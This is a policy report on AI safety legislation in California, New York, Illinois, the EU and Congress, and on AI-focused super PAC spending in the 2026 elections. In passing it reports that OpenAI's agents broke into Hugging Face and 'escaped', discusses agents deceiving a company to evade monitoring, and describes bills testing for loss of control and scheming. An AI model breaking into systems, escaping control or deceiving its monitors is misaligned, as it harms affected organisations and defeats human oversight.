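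Five days later, 53 organisations and advocates published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, which draws on a decade of research into AI's harms, according to EPIC (2024), a privacy group that helped to write it. The report accused Schumer of starting with industry "in the driver's seat", according to Axios' *Shadow AI report released* (2024), and called for any future process to begin with civil society and give real power to the communities that AI affects. The seat count only partly supports the accusation, because civil society had nearly as many seats as industry in the first six forums. The critics have a stronger case on the outcome. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums a "stalling tactic" and asked for rules that make companies prove their products safe before release. Russell and Bengio had asked for similar rules.

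Both camps could therefore claim to have lost. IBM, which opposed licences for AI models, praised the roadmap and promised to help carry it out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a guest at the second forum, said it was telling that the groups celebrating had always opposed AI regulation. He, Kak, West and the American Civil Liberties Union blamed the priority given to industry or defence, not talk of extinction. The roadmap contains no strong proposals against extinction, though one would expect some if warnings about extinction had pushed discrimination out of it.

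The Future of Life Institute treated the vague Senate roadmap as a starting point for legislation. In June it published *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap*, which offered recommendations that committees could turn into bills. The civil society groups behind the shadow report wanted Congress to start again from their own research.

### The House roundtable of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee invited AI executives, academics and other experts to a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country, in its race to develop AI, might be "engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, reproduces a news report of the meeting.

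Robert Atkinson, who founded ITIF and had attended Schumer's forum on the workforce, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us. He also said the government should seriously fund AI safety research, because people needed to know much more about how the models work. His colleague Omaar had put a similar view to the Senate in 2023. The bigger change was that in 2026 a Republican with no obvious connection to AI safety groups raised the subject himself, at a meeting about American power. In 2023 it was Schumer who had put extinction on the agenda and asked every guest about it.

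He had a reason, because many members had become worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because it could break into the computers of banks and government agencies. Anthropic was describing something its model could already do, whereas the pause letter that Schumer mentioned in 2023 was mainly a warning about what AI might do later.

Members raised present harms at the same meeting. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and William Timmons, a Republican, asked about fake pornography made from people's likenesses. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, brought up AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. One of the experts, Overton, who had counted the roadmap's references to bias, told members that voters expected Congress, not the companies, to protect them.

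The prospects for legislation looked no better. In November 2023 Schumer had said that bills would come within months. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, now said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards, and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire".

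## Which warnings are written into bills, and who supports them

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, but California, New York and the European Union have, and many governments now regulate chatbots, fake pornography or biased software. A bill is better evidence than a hearing of what lawmakers accept, because writing one requires them to define the harm, say who must prevent it and set a penalty. By this measure, the warning about catastrophe has reached lawmakers, though the laws require much less of companies than most safety researchers wanted. Warnings about present harms have led to more laws, and lawmakers have weakened or delayed several of those too.

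### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. It defined "critical harm" as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
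- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The fine for a first offence could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, so $100 million if the computing cost $1 billion.

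The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) presented SB 1047 as a response to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". But the bill's definition of harm covered disasters that society would survive, not extinction. A disaster could meet that definition whether it was caused by a terrorist who got instructions from a chatbot or by a machine with the wrong goal.

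In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill. SB 1047 had three such sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction; the youth group Encode Justice; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The committee's list of 39 supporters from June 2024 consists mostly of AI safety groups, start-ups and investors, and includes one trade union, SEIU California. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, said they would support the bill if lawmakers amended it.

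All 19 outright opponents on the list were business groups. They included the technology industry's main lobbies but also associations of fuel retailers and road barricade suppliers, so the state's Chamber of Commerce had probably called on its usual allies. The Chamber argued that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk uses, the same objection Andrew Ng had made to rules for AI models.

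The bill passed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that smaller models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict rules to a large model doing something trivial and none to a small one making important decisions.

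Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month. The European Audiovisual Observatory counts 17 bills and says they mainly dealt with deepfakes and the use of people's likenesses.

### What survived in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, based partly on their report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

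Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must now publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state confidential summaries about models they use internally. All developers above the 10²⁶ threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks are protected if they speak out.

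The law does not require a developer to be able to shut a model down or to hold back a dangerous one. To win over opponents, lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, which concerned the companies it covered, applies at least as well to SB 53. A start-up with little revenue that spent $200 million on a very large model would have faced all of SB 1047's duties. Under SB 53 it has to publish only basic facts about the model and report incidents. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made this complaint about SB 53 in 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom signed the bill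 anyway, which suggests he objected more to what SB 1047 required than to which companies it covered.

SB 53 is nevertheless more explicit than SB 1047 about losing control of AI. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 did not list evading control separately.

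Six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which exposed a gap in the law's reporting rule. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no injuries are known. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in if its agents had deceived the company to get around its monitoring and this had materially increased the risk of catastrophe, but a lawyer could argue either way. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident in which a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An earlier draft of SB 53 was also broader, but lawmakers narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

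The weaker bill attracted a broader coalition. Its 56 listed supporters include three labour organisations, children's groups such as Common Sense Media, and Oakland Privacy, which this time gave its support without conditions. The Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research are also listed. Neither DAIR nor the AI Now Institute appears on either bill's list, though an organisation may be absent because it lacked time or staff.

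New York followed a similar course in June 2025, when its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act also covered some smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

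That December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She said the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then won back part of what she had removed, according to City & State New York (2025).

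MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) compares the versions of the bill. The final law dropped the ban on risky releases and the rules for imitation models. It also cut fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Bores had already removed outside audits and whistleblower protections before the legislature voted.

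The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, defines catastrophic risk almost the same way as California's. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, funded by large developers, to oversee the law, which takes effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) shows Gounardes's office celebrating a victory over millions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies, but the companies had avoided the ban and most of the fines.

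Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that both states had dropped. A law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Discrimination, chatbots and fake pornography

Colorado passed the leading American law on AI discrimination in May 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. Inside Global Tech expected the two to become rival models for other states. Colorado's law covers software that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses that use the software must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

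A job applicant rejected because a hiring program ranked her too low would have the right to know that the employer had used AI, to learn the main reasons for her rejection, and to appeal to a person where practical. She could not sue under the law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked lawmakers to revise it before it took effect. Business groups and consumer advocates could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to the end of June 2026. That December President Trump issued an order telling officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court, and he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. He also asked Congress to override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety.

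Laws to protect children have passed more easily. New York requires companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, to have a procedure for users who mention self-harm. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, has a similar rule and lets people sue if a violation injures them. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the child every three hours that it is not human. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted in the state that year.

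But Newsom vetoed two stronger bills the same day he signed SB 243. One would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show that certain harms were not foreseeable. The other would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He had now vetoed strict bills and signed milder ones on both catastrophic risks and present harms.

Lawmakers have been most willing to ban fake sexual images. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI. The act requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Only two House members voted against it. According to the European Commission, a European ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

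The European ban came in an amendment to the EU's AI Act that also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules will now apply to hiring software from December 2027, so lawmakers acted quickly for victims of fake pornography but made job applicants wait another 16 months. Fake nudes have obvious victims and few defenders, whereas thousands of employers use hiring software, and it is often hard to prove that the software treated someone unfairly.

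### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it sorted AI systems by use. A program that ranked job applicants would face strict rules, but a general-purpose model, which has many possible uses, had no clear place in the scheme. The Future of Life Institute campaigned to have such models included. Google and Microsoft wanted the main duties to fall on businesses that adapted the models for risky uses. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had made a similar case to European officials, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

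AI ethics researchers sided with the institute on this question, weeks after the quarrel over its pause letter. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and others published a policy brief that opposed any exemption for general-purpose models. They argued that some harms come from the training data, and that a small business that buys access to a model cannot fix them.

That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising start-up, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against binding rules. The European Parliament refused, and the final compromise has two levels:

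- Developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models.
- Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations count as a "systemic risk" unless the developer shows otherwise. Their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The first level mostly addresses the concerns of ethics researchers, and the second those of safety researchers. The European threshold is also a tenth of California's, low enough to cover a model the size of GPT-4. These duties have applied since August 2025. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

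### Proposals in Congress

Dozens of AI bills are before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who had run the "Oversight of AI" hearings, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing or pay at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control and "scheming", among other dangers. The department would also have to suggest ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. A month later the same senators proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

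The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, is closer to the state laws. Obernolte, a California Republican, wants it to protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" and give developers clear rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would replace differing state rules with a national standard.

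Most of these negotiations involve preemption, a federal override of state law. In 2025 House Republicans backed a clause to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

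Senators were working on their own bill, which would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators to introduce it in mid-September, but *Politico* reported an impasse the next day. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed a framework with mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, said a federal framework could help consumers and companies, but only if it overrode state laws.

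The most ambitious proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who had sent OpenAI the 23 questions. Their bill would create a federal agency to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI.

None of these proposals has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

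| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main concern | Main requirement or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Catastrophe | Safety plans, shutdown ability, audits, no unreasonably risky releases |
| California SB 53 | In force | Catastrophe | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Catastrophe | Much the same, with faster reports |
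| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Catastrophe | Annual audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Both | Documentation for most models, risk controls for the largest |
| Colorado AI Act | Passed 2024, start postponed in 2025 | Present harms | Reasonable care against discrimination |
| California SB 243 and New York's chatbot law | In force | Present harms | Self-harm procedures, notice that the chatbot is not human |
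| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | Present harms | Removal of intimate images within 48 hours |
| EU nudification ban | In force | Present harms | Ban on the apps |
| Hawley–Blumenthal risk bill | Not passed | Mainly catastrophe | Compulsory federal testing |
| GUARD Act | Not passed | Present harms | No AI companions for minors |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Catastrophe | Risk plans, audits, one national standard |
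| Senate frontier bill | Draft | Unsafe models | Power to block models, override of state laws |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not passed | AI incidents | Incident reports |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Not passed | Superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI |
| Ten-year block on state AI laws | Rejected by the Senate, 2025 | Differing state rules | No new safeguards |

### Do the companies want these laws?

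Critics of the industry argue that talk of extinction leads to regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are meant to restrain. If so, large AI companies would be expected to support bills based on those warnings. SB 1047 was a good test of this because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the statement on extinction the year before.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate to require licences, but 15 months later OpenAI opposed a bill that did not require them. Anthropic supported the bill only after lawmakers made changes it wanted, such as dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed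 its costs.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby whose corporate partners have included Google and Amazon, argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers. Google would have had little reason to oppose the bill if it had expected protection from competitors.

Anthropic was the only leading developer on SB 53's list of supporters. It told lawmakers that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, and would stop competitors from cutting back on safety to get ahead. Its support could reflect commercial interest, since the bill would restrain rivals while requiring little change from Anthropic, or a sincere fear that competition would erode everyone's safety work. The support alone can't show which motive mattered more.

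SB 53 is a poor way to keep out start-ups, because even a company earning $400 million a year is exempt from most of the work. Only developers just above the revenue threshold are at a real disadvantage. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.01% from one earning $50 billion. Few companies with so little revenue train models large enough for the law to cover.

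Companies have not consistently preferred laws about catastrophe to laws about present harms. Meta opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Technology lobbies fought both Colorado's discrimination law and California's safety bill. How much a law would cost them seems to predict their position better than the kind of harm it addresses.

A more plausible version of the capture argument is that companies want a weak federal law to override stronger state ones. OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to override state AI laws, and Meta and Google also pressed for national rules. Ethics researchers have particular reason to worry about how Congress words an override. Colorado could still protect job applicants if the override covered only catastrophic risk, but if it covered AI in general, a federal law about biological weapons could cancel a state law about hiring. Safety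 groups could lose too, which is one reason some of them object to federal drafts that the industry might welcome.

Rules on who may audit AI systems could also benefit companies. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes conversations with people involved in drafting federal bills that would license outside evaluators. Some wanted to license only for-profit companies, or to exclude anyone funded by people with ties to AI developers. The second rule could disqualify every group that takes money from Coefficient Giving, because Dustin Moskovitz, who funds it, invested in Anthropic. It would remove a real conflict of interest, but might also leave developers to choose among less experienced evaluators. These are second-hand accounts of private conversations, and no published bill yet contains such terms.

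### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In November he outlined legislation for the slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept independent evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

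The plan is stricter than anything Anthropic had supported before. SB 1047 would have let a developer judge for itself whether a model was safe enough to release, while Amodei would let the government stop training. Altman's position had moved even further. In May 2025 he had told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. But he and the others backed a general call, which commits their companies to much less than supporting a bill's text would.

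David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a venture capitalist, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Parts of the plan would suit Anthropic, which could easily afford resident evaluators. A waiting period that applied to everyone would also make it harder for a competitor to overtake the leading companies suddenly.

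The waiting period would also be a heavy burden on Anthropic. Its models already write most of its code, so it would lose two or three months of help from its best new model each time it made a large advance. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models would face no such delay. Sacks's charge would be much stronger if the final bill applied the same duties to small developers, or to open-weight models that lag months behind the frontier. An exemption like the one in SB 53, for companies earning less than $500 million, would address much of it.

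## Election spending on AI regulation

Super PACs focused on AI spent about $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections. The largest network wanted light regulation and its main rival wanted stronger safeguards, though most of their advertisements were about other subjects. In 2022, one of effective altruism's biggest donors had provided almost all the money for a super PAC.

### Protect Our Future and the 2022 primaries

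Before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $23 million to a super PAC called Protect Our Future, which spent about $24 million in the 2022 Democratic primaries. Its stated aim was to elect people who would prepare for pandemics. Longtermists regard pandemics, like AI, as a possible cause of human extinction.

The super PAC spent at least $7 million on Carrick Flynn, a candidate in Oregon's new 6th district. Flynn was an effective altruist who had studied AI policy at Oxford and at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and had never held office. He lost badly to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. A rival accused the super PAC of illegally coordinating with Flynn's campaign, and the super PAC denied it. One well-known way around the ban on coordination is for a campaign to publish the message it wants in a red box on its own website, which a super PAC then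 copies into its advertisements. Flynn's campaign may have done this.

Protect Our Future also spent at least $2 million on Lucy McBath in Georgia and $1 million on Shontel Brown in Ohio. Both won, but they were already members of Congress and might have won without the help.

### How the money affects lawmakers nobody attacks

The AI industry modeled its election spending on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake raises a very large fund, punishes candidates who support rules it dislikes, and gives money to allies and possible allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake quickly claimed credit.

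Lawmakers in other states can see what happened and decide to avoid the subject. Suppose a super PAC spends $8 million to defeat one supporter of AI regulation, and 40 other lawmakers then choose not to sponsor similar bills. The group has influenced each of them for $200,000 without running an advertisement in their districts. Unspent money can have the same effect. In July 2026 the largest AI network still had $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and any member of Congress could imagine being its next target. This influence is very hard to measure because there is no record of the bills lawmakers decided not to introduce.

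Super PACs have to name their donors, but the non-profits that work with them usually don't. These non-profits can also lobby Congress and run advertisements about issues all year. Congressional staff can look up how much money a non-profit's affiliated super PAC has, so its lobbyists can apply pressure without threatening anyone.

### Leading the Future, Public First and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles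 up*, 2026). Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, had been Fairshake's chief spokesman.

The network has one super PAC for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats, and a non-profit called Build American AI. *Wired* reported in May that the non-profit was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected the non-profit to accounts that pretended to belong to critics of AI, one of which posted memes promoting violence. Build American AI said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

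Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center, another watchdog, has complained to the Federal Election Commission that such companies hide whom the super PACs are really paying.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants more transparency from AI companies and limits on chip exports, and it opposes preemption of state laws. Its non-profit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic said the group could not spend this money on federal elections.

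The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertisements, but the gift may still increase election spending. If Public First Action would otherwise have spent other donors' money on research and lobbying, it can now spend that money on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave the network $1 million without this limit. The public can't trace all of the nearly $50 million that Public First Action says it has raised.

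Few of the main donors have documented ties to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried openly belonged to the movement. Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge but has not identified as an effective altruist. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which the founder of an effective altruism student group initially funded, though this is weak evidence of Carson's own beliefs. Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman have no known ties to the movement, nor does Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has spent millions of dollars supporting candidates who want AI regulation. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that also wants regulation, gets money from teachers' and professors' unions and the left-wing Working Families Party.

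### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In October 2025 he entered the race for Jerry Nadler's seat in Congress. The Manhattan district is strongly Democratic, so the real contest was the party's June 2026 primary.

Leading the Future spent $8.16 million against Bores, and Public First spent $13.16 million supporting him. The combined $21.3 million was 42% of the $50.7 million that Sledge found the two networks had spent in all the primaries. Larsen promised another $3.5 million for Bores, and Guardrails Alliance also supported him. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) puts the outside money for all candidates at over $40 million, the most in any House primary of the year.

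The attacks on Bores concerned immigration more than AI. He had worked for Palantir, a data company that sells software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, Wright quotes an advertisement that said "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Bores says he left Palantir in 2019 because he disagreed with its ICE contract. Bloomberg News reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and profited from it, is a donor to Leading the Future and so helped pay for advertisements that attacked Bores for working there.

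Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Stan notes that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that Democratic voters reject AI regulation. Lasher had other advantages, and the outcome alone can't show how many votes the advertisements changed.

But Leading the Future could achieve its aim without voters rejecting regulation. *Politico* had described that aim as hurting Bores so badly that other politicians would avoid the issue, and by that standard his defeat gave the group the example it wanted. Bores, however, told the *Intercept* that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

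Other lawmakers' later actions fit Bores's account better. Jay Obernolte introduced his bill on catastrophic risk in July, 29 House members signed Greg Casar's questions to OpenAI in August, and Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory safety standards in October. Some lawmakers may still have stayed silent out of fear. OpenAI's escaped agents had also given members a new reason to act, which could have outweighed the fear the primary created.

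Bores became more sought after. In September he told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned. All were Democrats. Bores had just started Who Decides, a non-profit with $10 million to help organisations in 11 battleground states develop their own positions on AI.

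### Why the published totals differ

News reports give very different figures for AI money in the 2026 elections, mostly because their counts end on different dates and include different groups. WYSU (2026) reported a June count by OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign spending. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) counted only the two biggest groups. In August, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) used a wider count from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, sorted groups by whether they promote AI or distrust it.

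| Source | Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets, in WYSU | To mid-June | $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, races for Congress |
| CNBC | To end of June | At least $44 million | The two biggest groups, 40 candidates |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Arizona Capitol Times | To mid-August | $55.5 million | AI-focused groups, federal races |
| Sledge | Primaries only | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
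| Rouhandeh | To late October | About $50 million | $29 million from groups that promote AI, $21 million from sceptics |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | To early November | $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats |

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives an even larger figure, but about $170 million of it came from cryptocurrency groups, which leaves roughly the same $79 million. None of these figures includes the more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, that Arizona Capitol Times reports was spent on state races. State legislatures have passed most American AI laws, so that money may matter as much as what the better-known networks spent on congressional races.

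The fundraising totals are harder to reconcile. In July CNBC reported that the two main groups had raised more than $200 million, based on the groups' own statements. A month later Tech Influence Watch found only $107 million for all AI-focused groups. Part of the difference is probably money that the non-profits raised, which super PAC filings don't show.

Leading the Future's own figures have a similar gap. It spent $27.4 million on primaries and about $10 million on the general election, and had just over $20 million left. More than $80 million of the $140 million it had announced is unaccounted for. Some of this may have paid for Build American AI, staff and state campaigns, and some may have been pledged but not yet paid.

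AI money was also a small part of election spending. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counts about $4 billion of outside spending on House and Senate races, so the $79 million in AI money is roughly 2%. Elon Musk alone gave more than $400 million, for many reasons besides AI.

### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Leading the Future supported Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, whom one advertisement praised for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs (ArcaMax, 2026). In Tennessee, Public First praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's safety online. The super PACs' names, such as "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values", don't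 mention AI either (Texas Tribune, 2026).

Advertising on issues other than AI makes sense for a group that wants to win. If Manhattan Democrats care more about immigration than about safety plans for frontier models, an advertisement about ICE will hurt a candidate more than one about AI. Other lawmakers will still know why the group wanted to beat him. But the winner of such a race can't claim that voters endorsed any position on AI. Hoyle's supporters did not learn from the advertisement whether she would let Congress override Oregon's AI laws.

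Other campaigns did talk about AI and the companies behind it. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found such messages from Democrats and their allies in 136 races for Congress and governor, with estimated spending of about $60 million. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The most common messages blamed data centres for the cost of living or accused technology companies of buying influence in Washington. Some warned about AI's dangers, its effects on children, or its use in denying people health cover. Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, counted messages about them in general, so fewer than 136 races may have had advertisements specifically about AI.

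Very little of this concerned extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligence and create a federal AI agency. He called AI the most important issue of the election, but talked to voters about it mainly in terms of jobs and affordability. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline", and a Democratic group repeated the name in an advertisement.

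The advertisements were therefore closer to the concerns of AI ethics researchers than to those of safety researchers, although AI ethics organisations had spent little. None of the main ones, such as DAIR or the AI Now Institute, is among the spenders in White's account of the competitive races. American charities cannot support candidates, so an ethics organisation would first have to create a separate political group, as the Center for AI Safety has done for its lobbying. Unions and Democratic campaigns spread part of the ethics researchers' message but mostly left out discrimination. Voters were probably much more likely to see an advertisement about electricity bills than one about biased hiring software.

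### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes partly to anger over data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, their largest investment in a competitive general election race, but she lost to Andrews in a normally safe Republican state.

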